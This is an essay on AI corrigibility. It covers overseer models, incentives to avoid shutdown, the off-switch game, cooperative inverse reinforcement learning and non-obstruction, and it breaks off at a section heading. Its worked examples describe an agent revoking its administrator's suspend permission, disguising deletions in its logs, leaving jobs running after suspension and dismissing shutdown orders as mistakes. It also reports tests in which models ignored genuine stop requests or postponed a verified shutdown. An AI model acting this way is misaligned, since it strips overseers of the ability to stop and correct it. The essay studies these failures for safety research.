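# What a Corrigible AI System Must Understand About Its Human Overseers

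## Correction, shutdown and the idea of an overseer model

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction from its overseers and help them carry it out. The overseers are the people responsible for the system and entitled to intervene. An intervention can mean stopping the system, switching it off, retraining it, giving it a different goal or overruling one of its decisions. Programmers take corrigibility for granted in ordinary software because a program with a bug does nothing to avoid being patched. But a system that plans ahead towards a goal may have a reason to avoid a patch, because the patch could keep it from reaching that goal.

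Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion to AI research and listed four things that a corrigible system does at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.
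4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

How much a corrigible system should help with its own correction or shutdown is open to dispute. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, mainly requires that the system not interfere. The entry describes a system that would rebuild a destroyed shutdown button as corrigible in a stronger sense, but leaves that sense out of its main specification because people may prefer an AI to stay passive about its own shutdown.

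For example, a company might use an agent to reorganise its shared files. The agent can move, rename, merge and delete about ten thousand documents, and it can write small programs that run on a schedule. An administrator reads its activity log and can suspend it with a single command. For this agent, every item on the 2015 list depends on facts about the administrator: what she intends when she types the command, what she would conclude from the log, and whether she knows that the command has stopped working. The agent's overseer model is whatever it represents about such facts, explicitly or not.

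### Why an agent would avoid being stopped

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a system that chooses among actions according to what it expects them to bring about. A utility function ranks the possible outcomes by giving each a number, higher for better. Since an action can usually lead to several outcomes, the theory weighs each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

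EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a. On this theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The theory describes a pattern of choice, and does not require the machine to have feelings or to store a table of numbers.

Suppose the file agent's utility is the number of files in their proper place by Friday. If no one stops it, it will place all 10,000. There is a 20% chance that the administrator stops it at 5,000, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 9,000. Now suppose it could first revoke her permission to suspend it, which would take as long as placing 100 files. That plan yields 9,900, so the agent prefers it. The calculation gives no value to survival itself or to harming the administrator. Being stopped means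 fewer files in place, as it would mean fewer of almost anything else an agent might pursue. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot built to win at chess, which would resist being reworked to play checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

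How far this generalises is less settled than the arithmetic suggests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown under most ways of assigning rewards, because a shut-down agent can never reach any other state. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gets a weaker result for an agent whose desires are drawn at random. He finds a bias towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave more choices open later, but none towards survival as such. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's preferences, and that a request to stop is itself evidence that carrying on would do harm.

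These objections count against the claim that nearly every possible agent resists being stopped. They don't change the case of the file agent, which prefers to avoid interruption because it values only the finished task, an interruption would leave part of it undone, and preventing one takes little effort. Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires also matters here, because retraining is a form of correction. Researchers have tried to remove the incentive to resist shutdown, for instance through utility indifference, a method that adjusts the utility function so that the agent gains nothing from making shutdown more or less likely.

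### When a switch is enough

These problems do not arise with simple machines. Soares and colleagues note that it is straightforward to make a less powerful agent shut down when a button is pressed. A script that renames files in alphabetical order stops when the administrator kills the process. It has no representation of her and needs none, because its output cannot affect the shutdown mechanism, her judgement, or any program that would continue running in its place.

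Problems start when the agent has more options. The 2015 paper lists disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating the programmers into leaving the button alone, and constructing new agents that have no button. The file agent could do the equivalent of most of these. It could change the permissions on the folder that holds the suspend command, word its log so that a mass deletion looks routine, or leave behind a nightly job that keeps moving files after the agent is suspended. It could also change the permissions or leave the job behind by accident while tidying. To avoid changing the permissions by accident, it has to represent that this folder, unlike the others, is how somebody stops it.

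Cutting the power doesn't always solve the problem. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes between the person's request, the agent's decision to obey, and the shutdown. When someone unplugs a robot, the request takes effect whatever the robot decides. But an agent that has already created subagents that ignore the request may be unable to shut down fully even if it obeys.

A capable agent will probably have some model of its surroundings in any case. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind for agents that pursue goals made up of several steps. They assumed only competence: on every goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. From such an agent's choices alone, one can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one situation to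 another, with an error no larger than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and goals of 51 steps, a probability of 0.5 can be estimated to within 0.1. An agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action need not contain a world model, which is consistent with the example of the renaming script. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

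The theorem gives only limited support for the claim that a competent file agent must have a model of the administrator, even though she is part of its environment. It assumes that every situation can be reached from every other, which is true if she pauses the agent but not if she shuts it down permanently. It also assumes that the probabilities never change, but people change their minds. Finally, it guarantees little about rare events. If the administrator steps in after 1% of a certain kind of action, the same flawless 51-step agent may be off by about two percentage points, so it could estimate the rate as zero. Interventions on a system that mostly works are rare, so an agent could be excellent at filing and still have almost no idea when she will stop it.

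### The parts of the model

An overseer model has four parts. The first is the administrator's goals for the shared drive, such as helping staff find things and keeping contracts where the auditors expect them. The second is her likely interventions, meaning the ways she might stop or redirect the agent and what would prompt her to do so. She would probably suspend it for deleting folders at noon on a working day, but probably not for merging two empty ones. The third is the burden its actions place on her and her colleagues, such as an evening spent restoring a backup. The fourth is her beliefs, whether or not they are true. For example, she may think the nightly backup is running when it failed on Tuesday.

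An agent can be good at some of these and bad at others. It might learn from old logs exactly when the administrator tends to step in, but not why. It might understand her goals perfectly but fail to notice her mistake about the backup. It would then be wrong to read her silence as approval, because she would have stopped the deletions had she known. Harms overlap with goals, since a harm is a setback to something somebody wants. The two are still worth separating, because an agent can often tell that a step is hard to undo without knowing what the files are for.

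All four parts depend on the agent knowing whose goals and beliefs are in question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate overseers, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily current models fail to act on this distinction. The researchers hid fake orders to halt in files and query results that seven models read while working on command-line tasks, with 32 orders per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Claude Fable 5 for one and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. When stop requests in the same kind of task were genuine, but arrived as plain text that the models could not authenticate, Gemini failed to comply 4% of the time, Fable 5 23% and Qwen 47.5%. Thirty-two trials per model is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern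 if the models differed more in their general readiness to stop than in their skill at telling who is asking.

### What each requirement asks the system to represent

What counts as halting can be unclear, even though tolerating a stop looks like the least demanding item on the 2015 list, requiring the agent only to recognise the command and its sender and then halt. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives the shutdown signal partway through constructing a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built would require parts of it to stay active for hours or days. The file agent faces a smaller version of this problem when the command arrives with half the payroll folder moved. Finishing the move makes matters worse if the administrator suspects that the agent is corrupting files, but leaving payroll split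 across two places is the bigger nuisance if she only wants the network free for an hour. To assist her as well as stop, the agent needs some idea of why she is stopping it.

To avoid deceiving or manipulating its overseer, an agent needs a model of her beliefs. If it deleted some files, a daily report of "4,000 files tidied" can be true and still leave her thinking that nothing was deleted. To notice this, the agent must represent what she will infer from the report as well as what the report states. Arbital raises the opposite possibility, an AI built to have no incentive to become good at modelling minds. Such a system would be bad at manipulating people, but also at noticing when it had misled someone by accident.

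To repair safety measures, or report that they have broken, the agent needs to know every step by which the administrator decides to stop it and then does so. The suspend command is only the last step. If the reorganisation moves a settings file and her alert e-mails stop, the command still works, but nothing prompts her to use it. The agent also needs to know which failures she is unaware of, or it will send her either far too many notices or none.

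To preserve correctability, an agent must allow for future interventions, possibly by an administrator who has not yet been hired. The nightly job must stop when the agent does, and someone has to be able to find it. The 2015 paper leaves open how much effort the agent should put into this. Unlimited effort would be wrong, because the agent might use valuable resources to verify repeatedly that it could still shut down. To decide how much is right, the agent must estimate how much the extra checking would burden its overseers and how much losing control would harm them.

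The 2015 list omits the costs of stopping. Carey and Everitt include them in a formal variant of corrigibility for shutdown, which has three conditions. The agent is obedient if it and its subagents always shut down when the person asks. It ensures vigilance if the person does ask whenever, on the information she has, stopping would be better for her than continuing. It is cautious if shutting it down leaves her, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral baseline. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has non-negative expected value for her. Caution is needed because an obedient agent could otherwise avoid being told to shut down by making itself indispensable. For example, a file agent could replace the company's index with one that only it could read. The administrator could still stop it at any time, but would have no good reason to. Carey and Everitt also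 stress that an agent has shutdown corrigibility only relative to a particular human and interaction, so a model of overseers in general may not fit that person.

### Having the model and using it well

An accurate overseer model does not make an agent corrigible. Soares and colleagues distinguish the utility function U that an agent actually maximises from U*, the one its programmers meant to give it. An agent that discovers the difference has learned something true and important about its overseers' goals, but by default it also has a reason to hide the difference from them, because switching to U* would score badly under U. A penalty for deception does not obviously help, because the agent then has a reason to look for ways of shaping their beliefs that the penalty does not cover.

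In Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking can influence a user's decision about whether to leave. One policy they consider manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever that is best, because it has correctly inferred whether the user values the conversation, but the user has no control over it.

Tests on current systems show a mild form of the same gap. Biyani and colleagues gave models a tool for checking whether a stop request came from the trusted operator. In replayed sessions of real software development, only 1.4% of responses failed to comply, but about three-fifths of those came after the tool had confirmed the request was genuine. In another test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, explaining that its fix was complete but not yet submitted. A model's stated reason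 may not be its real one, but uncertainty about who was asking cannot explain these cases, so a better check on the sender would not have prevented them.

A file agent that is fully disposed to defer to its administrator, but has a poor grasp of what she knows, will still keep deleting files while she trusts a backup that no longer exists. Giving an agent the right disposition is a separate problem from giving it an accurate model of its overseer. The most general form of the disposition problem, which Arbital calls the "hard problem of corrigibility", is to build an agent that reasons as though it may be flawed in ways it cannot detect.

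## Inferring what the overseers want, and when that leads to deference

One proposal tries to derive deference from the AI's model of its overseer. An agent that aims to serve its overseer's goals but is unsure what they are may have a reason to let her stop it, because her decision to stop it is evidence about those goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea in a two-player game where each player makes one decision.

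### The off-switch game

The players are a person and a machine. The machine is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the person. She knows U. The machine does not, but it has a probability for each value U might take, and it wants whatever is best for her. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene. This is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
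- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose she is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is zero or more and switches the machine off when U is negative. Deferring is then worth U in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is worth at least as much on average as either alternative. It is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

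For example, the file agent might consider merging two departments' folders. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the merger is worth +10 to the administrator and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Merging without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the agent asks first, she blocks the merger in the bad case, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the expected harm that her veto prevents.

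The argument works even if the agent is 99% sure that the merger is a good idea, although it then gains very little by asking. But the administrator's choice must depend on U, the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with a bolt of lightning, which might also shut the agent down. If the agent models her as a random event that lets the action through with probability p whatever its value, deferring is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. So the agent has to represent her as someone who intervenes for reasons. The game also assumes that asking has no downside and that she knows exactly what the action is worth, whereas a real administrator may have to judge from an incomplete log.

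### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the administrator gets it wrong with chance e, so that she sometimes blocks a good merger and sometimes allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

If she errs a tenth of the time, deferring is still worth 5.08. Its value falls to 2.8, the same as merging without asking, when her error rate e is about 0.35. Above that rate, the agent expects to serve her better by going ahead. More generally, if G is the expected gain from the good cases (here 6) and L is the expected loss from the bad ones (here 3.2), an agent that would otherwise act stops deferring once e passes L / (G + L).

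The e in this calculation is the agent's estimate of how often the administrator errs, which may be far from the true rate. Even a careful administrator cannot stop an agent that has come to believe she is careless. Deference therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about both her goals and how well her interventions reflect them.

Errors need not be equally likely in every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability

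π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track U. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Their example of a negative result is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain it should drive on, and the toddler pressing a big red button would reveal almost nothing about whether it should. The formula gives the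 same answer if the car has mistaken a competent adult for a toddler.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the machine extremely unsure of what people want. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthened the machine's incentive to wait, but that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Making it more uncertain than that made it less useful, and the loss grew faster when it had more actions to choose from.

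Even a very low rate of misleading answers can end deference. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, when the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90 by the assistant's estimate. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she answers accurately. If more than about 1.2% of her answers misrepresent what she wants, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Neth allows that this rate may be too pessimistic, but notes that a similar example works for any rate above zero if the assistant is more confident that booking is right. Misleading answers also seem widespread to Neth, since the assistant may mishear the user, and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves, or mislead for strategic reasons. Designers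 could hardly fix this by having the assistant assume that people never mislead, because many useful tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology.

An assistant can also learn from a user's answer without deferring to it. If it could hear her answer and then do as it liked, it would never expect listening to leave it worse off. But if it thought 2% of her answers were misleading, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Even its willingness to listen depends on assumptions. Neth notes that the standard proof that free information is worth having applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or suspects its own updating may go wrong, can have reason to refuse free information.

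Thorstad defends the lesson of the off-switch game by pointing out that people can say how strongly they object. An emphatic request to stop should raise the agent's estimate of the chance of a rare catastrophe. The arithmetic above supports him if the agent already takes such outcomes seriously. Suppose the file agent is 99% sure that a merger is worth +10. If the remaining 1% is a loss of 8, the agent stops deferring once it thinks she errs more than 0.8% of the time. If the remaining 1% is a loss of 500, it keeps deferring until the error rate reaches about 34%. In Neth's example of a high-stakes failure, an agent has a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange, and it goes ahead without asking because it thinks the plan is very probably right. Whether a strong objection would stop such an agent depends on how much probability it had already given to the plan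 being a disaster.

In a later version of the game, from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the person tells the machine her preferences among some options, and the machine uses these to estimate her values. If she is fully rational, the machine always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her values. A system that produces a single best guess about what she wants, as standard neural networks do, does not meet this condition.

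They also found a problem in a common way of training language models, where people must pick the better of two answers. Someone who finds the answers impossible to compare still has to choose, and may choose differently the next time. An agent trained on such choices could mistake this inconsistency for irrationality and underestimate how reliable people are about the things they do have clear views on, which would give it less reason to defer.

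### Learning goals through cooperation

The off-switch game is a small instance of a broader framework set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person's behaviour and infers which goals would make that behaviour optimal. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine act in the same environment over many steps and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goals. The person knows these goals, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over them. Researchers also call such games assistance games.

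A machine that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself. Sharing the reward prevents that mistake. It also gives her a reason to teach the machine, because watching her make coffee efficiently is a poor way for it to learn where the spare beans are, or what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of teaching in which a person makes two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples, and a machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a machine that sees two paperclips will infer a clear preference and make 90 more, for a total of about 47.8. If she makes one of each, the machine infers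 that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own work and gains more than 3 overall. A machine that always read her behaviour as her best attempt at the immediate task would misunderstand many such lessons.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy needs to depend only on the current situation and the machine's probability distribution over the human's goals. In this framework, a single distribution can therefore serve as the goals part of an overseer model. Planning with that distribution is harder. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), even the much faster methods found since 2016 are too slow for planning while a system is running. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to assistants built on language models. It describes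 the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and lets the user correct the assistant or end the conversation after it acts. The assistant calculates the best help for the user in its internal model, which differs from the simulated user it is tested on, just as any real assistant's model would differ from its actual user.

The framework also assumes that a person has a definite utility function to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that doubt about which utility function a person has is different from doubt about whether she has one. An administrator may want staff to find documents easily and also want confidential ones kept apart, but have no fixed rate at which she would trade one goal for the other. An assistance-game agent would treat her inconsistent decisions as noisy evidence of a rate that does not exist, and could become confident in its estimate.

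### Obedience and inferred preferences

A machine that learns from its overseer's orders will sometimes have reason to disobey one. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when disobedience helps the overseer. In their model, a person gives an order in each round and the machine chooses whether to follow it. She values each action according to its features, such as how much space it saves, but the machine doesn't know how much weight she gives each feature and has to infer this from her orders. They defined the machine's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as how much more reward she can expect from the action it chooses than from the one she ordered.

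If the machine's model is correct and it makes the best use of all the evidence, its autonomy advantage is never negative. It is fully obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best available action. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from the machine's autonomy, but the gain takes longer because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

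These results assume that the machine knows which features matter. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations where the machine had the wrong set of features. A machine that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, and it still ended up with the full advantage. A machine that lacked some of the relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that followed every order.

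The file agent shows why missing features are so damaging. Suppose it knows that the administrator values tidy folders and free disk space, but doesn't know that the law requires the company to keep certain records. She orders it to keep three near-identical copies of a contract. This is worse than keeping one by both standards it knows, so no weighting of them explains the order. Milli and colleagues proved that a machine of this kind will not follow an order that none of its hypotheses explains, even if it is the first order it receives. An agent that also estimated her reliability would take several such orders as a sign that she often makes mistakes, and would then have less reason to let her stop it.

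They compared two ways of estimating the weights. Averaging over all possible weights, each counted according to its probability, is optimal when the model is right. A cruder method picks the weights that make the orders so far most likely. A machine using the cruder method defers more readily, because it follows the person's first order whenever any weights could justify it. Its choices also stay the same if it has misjudged how error-prone she is, while the choices of a machine that averages can change.

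The crude method can also detect missing features. The machine obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing that order alone. If it often would not, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. Machines with this check did better than those without it when features were missing, and no worse when the list was complete.

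### An error the agent cannot suspect

The check finds only one kind of error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how other kinds can leave an agent unable to take correction from anyone, even though it is uncertain about its overseer's goals and rates her judgement highly.

In the main counterexample, an agent chooses between two options. Suppose the file agent can either do ordinary tidying, worth 1 to the administrator, or purge all old versions of the files. The purge is worth 2 if nobody needs the old versions and −50 if the auditors do. Each case is equally likely, and only the administrator knows which is true. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong in the agent's reward function. The faulty agent values the purge at 2 if nobody needs the old versions and at 54 if the auditors do. It does not consider that its reward function could be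 wrong, and it assumes that the administrator gives the right order more than 99% of the time.

Suppose the sign is wrong and the auditors need the files. The administrator orders ordinary tidying. The faulty agent looks for a situation in which this order would make sense and finds none, because it rates the purge above tidying whether or not the auditors need the files. So it concludes that the order is one of her rare slips and starts the purge. She tells it to shut down while there is still time. The agent also rates shutting down below finishing the purge in either case, so it concludes that this order is another slip. It considers two slips in a row very unlikely, but it has no other explanation.

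This combination occurs 5% of the time and loses the administrator 50, which lowers the average value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative whatever orders she gives, and she would do better not to use the agent.

Carey then considers a version of the agent with a hard-coded shutdown, which stops it whenever the human gives the command. She can now order tidying first and shutdown second. A working agent tidies and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the purge but is shut down before reaching it, so the average is 0.9. The shutdown stops protecting her if the agent can reach the purge by a route where the command does not work. The faulty agent thinks she wants the purge, so it does not expect her to stop it on purpose. It takes that route to avoid the small chance that she stops it by accident.

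Carey also describes an agent that would pass the test proposed by Milli and colleagues even though its model of the world treats two different actions as one. The file agent, for instance, might not distinguish archiving a document from deleting it. During the trial period, it watches the administrator repeatedly archive documents and perfectly predicts her orders. When it starts acting on its own, it deletes the documents instead.

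The probabilities and payoffs in these examples are invented, so the examples show that such failures are possible, not how common they would be. They also show that an agent needs to be uncertain about the right things. The file agent was unsure whether the auditors needed the files, but the files would have survived if it had been unsure about its own reward function. Carey argues that an agent unsure of everything that could matter would be impossible to build in practice, and prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works without any beliefs about goals.

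### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with a good model may have reason not to defer. In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources of information might prefer to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such sources as a separate condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated agent and a reasonably rational overseer.

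The file agent could learn a lot about the proposed merger by reading old e-mails. The table uses the same payoffs as the earlier example and varies only the agent's confidence that the merger is worth +10 rather than −8.

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.80 | 6.00 | 35% |
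| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

The agent has less reason to defer as its uncertainty shrinks. Once it has learned everything it can, the person's decision gives it no new information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Yudkowsky debated it with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, in an exchange printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

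The post describes an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes for the off switch, so it drops the first theory. Guessing between the other two would give it a 50% chance of being right, and making half of each would get it half of what it could achieve. If people left to themselves would achieve more than half of what the AI could, it does better by letting them switch it off. With a million theories instead of three, its guesses would be worth far less, and people would not have to be very effective for shutdown to be the best choice.

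But the AI can also stay on, resist the programmer, find out which of the three theories is correct, and then act on it. If it is much more capable than people, this beats every other option, including shutdown. It doesn't need to know the answer yet, only to expect that it will find out. And if people want none of the three, the AI will still settle on one of them and resist anyone who tries to change its mind. Yudkowsky says in the exchange that an agent stops inquiring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts.

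Russell replied that staying on to observe is itself an action and may do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. An agent unsure whether people would allow it to stay on should ask about that too. This is a good answer while the agent has real doubts about whether it should keep running, but it doesn't help if the agent has resolved those doubts wrongly, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

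Russell also thought the paperclip example was rigged, because it gives no probability to anything that people really want. With a sensible starting distribution, the agent would move towards the truth as it learned. If it ended up slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, that would probably still be far better than what they could achieve unaided.

On this view, a system with a good enough model of what its overseers want should act on that model, even when that means not deferring to them. If the file agent understands the administrator's goals correctly, and she is about to stop a merger because she has misread a report, letting her stop it makes things worse by her own standards. Milli and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about the long term, but recommended that machines err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

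Overseers can't easily tell a good enough model from a bad one. An agent that ignores the administrator because it knows better behaves the same way, and with the same confidence, as one that ignores her because of a sign error. Yudkowsky grants that an AI with a perfect rule for learning human values would do what people want. But they could not switch it off, and if the rule contained a mistake, the AI would not let them fix it. Neth raises a related problem with the off-switch game, which was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human goals exactly. If deference depends on the probabilities an agent starts with, designers have to get those right instead, and that may be just as hard.

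A defender of assistance games could accept this and answer that full updating is a long way off. Real agents will be uncertain about many things for years, and their overseers could use that time to improve the models. This seems to us the best reason to keep uncertainty in the design, but deference that depends on uncertainty is temporary, and the agent may be able to foresee when it will end.

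An AI could also defer for reasons other than uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a game in which an AI repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask for oversight, with the off-switch game as a special case. The AI in this game asks because it has learned that asking is rewarded in certain situations. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar suggestion by Paul Christiano that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising avoiding shutdown. A learned habit of deference need not fade as the AI gets to know people better, but it may fail in situations that the training did not cover.

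### Whether a wrong model corrects itself

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* traces the disagreement to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no further evidence will correct. A recent result in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests that a common way of learning goals can produce such a model. The paper starts from the fact that people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who orders vegetables rather than ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. An assistant that concludes she enjoys them will keep cooking more, when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

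They constructed an example in which a slight confusion of this sort is disastrous. We can adapt it to the file agent by imagining that the company has to prepare for audits. A day of preparation is worth −1 to the staff, and passing the audit the next day is worth 100. They then wait an average of 100 days before they can start preparing for another. The best policy is to prepare for a day, pass the audit and wait for the next one, which averages about 0.97 a day.

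Suppose the agent has seen how keen everyone is to prepare, and so values a day of preparation at +5 instead of −1. The other values in its model are correct. It calculates that passing audits as they come up is worth about 1.03 a day, while preparing forever is worth 5. So it keeps the staff preparing for an audit that never takes place. The true value of this policy is −1 a day, the worst of any policy for them.

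Marklund and colleagues then showed how an agent might pick up this confusion. A standard method of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people judge a short stretch of events only by the rewards it contains. If people also consider where the events are leading, and the method compares single steps, the reward it learns reflects how promising each situation is rather than how good the situation is in itself. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more choices of the same kind would not help.

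This weakens Russell's reassurance about small errors. Russell measured the error by its effect, as a loss of 0.1% of what people could have had, but an error that looks small in the reward function can have the largest possible effect on what the agent does. The example depends on a valuable outcome that occurs rarely and an unpleasant step towards it that the agent can repeat without limit. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments, but have not proved a general result. A learner that allowed for people's foresight might avoid confusing means with ends, though they doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly.

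The staff would naturally tell the agent to stop, but whether that works depends on how it interprets the order. If the agent considers it possible that the staff dislike preparing and only want to pass, the order is strong evidence for that, and it should change course. If it has already concluded that they value preparation, it can explain the order as a mistake on their part, as the agent with the sign error can.

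## Protecting the overseers' power without knowing their goals

An agent that defers because it is unsure what its overseer wants has less reason to defer as it learns her goals. Another approach is to have the agent protect her ability to pursue whatever goals she turns out to have. For example, an administrator may want a shared drive sorted by department, client or year, and she may later change her mind. An agent that keeps all of these options open to her does not have to guess which one she prefers.

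### Non-obstruction

Alexander Turner calls an AI non-obstructive if turning it on leaves people no less able to achieve any goal in some broad set S. For every goal P in S,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P(on) is how well a person would do, by the standards of P, if she pursued P with the AI running, and V_P(off) is how well she would do without it. She may have only one goal, but the condition covers all the goals in S that she might have had.

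Turner illustrates this with a game that can end in donuts, dogs or pancakes. Without the AI, a person can get donuts or dogs, whichever she prefers. The AI can bring about any of the three. If it always makes pancakes, it obstructs anyone who would rather have donuts or dogs, and if it always provides dogs, it obstructs anyone who prefers donuts. Every fixed choice obstructs someone, because the ending no longer depends on what the person wants. To avoid this, the AI has to leave some of the decision to her.

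Turner thinks this explains why people want corrigible AI, because an overseer who can correct an AI can redirect it towards her goal, whatever that is. But an AI can be non-obstructive without being corrigible, or corrigible without being non-obstructive. It might give people resources for almost any project and then leave them alone, in which case it would obstruct nobody even if they could never reprogram it. A corrigible AI might act so fast that nobody could correct it in time. Turner still expects designers to want the power of correction, since they can hardly be sure in advance that an AI will obstruct nobody. Carey and Everitt analyse non-obstruction alongside their own conditions for shutdown. One of these, caution, also compares a person's position with a baseline, but it uses only her actual values.

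A strict version of Turner's condition would forbid some useful advice. Suppose the administrator has not decided between goals P and Q. Her current plan is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. The agent could suggest a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. If it does, she will probably switch, and her prospects under Q will fall by 1%. When a critic raised this problem, Turner agreed that the condition should allow a small margin, such as requiring only 98% of what she could have achieved without the AI.

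A margin doesn't help if the agent overestimates her abilities. V_P(on) depends on what she would actually do if her goal were P, and she might walk into dangers that a brilliant planner would avoid. An agent that mistook her for such a planner could surround her with traps and still satisfy the condition by its own calculations. Turner offers non-obstruction as a way for people to analyse AI systems, so he doesn't need to explain how a machine would estimate her abilities, but a machine that tried to be non-obstructive would have to estimate them.

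### Measuring how far people can change the agent

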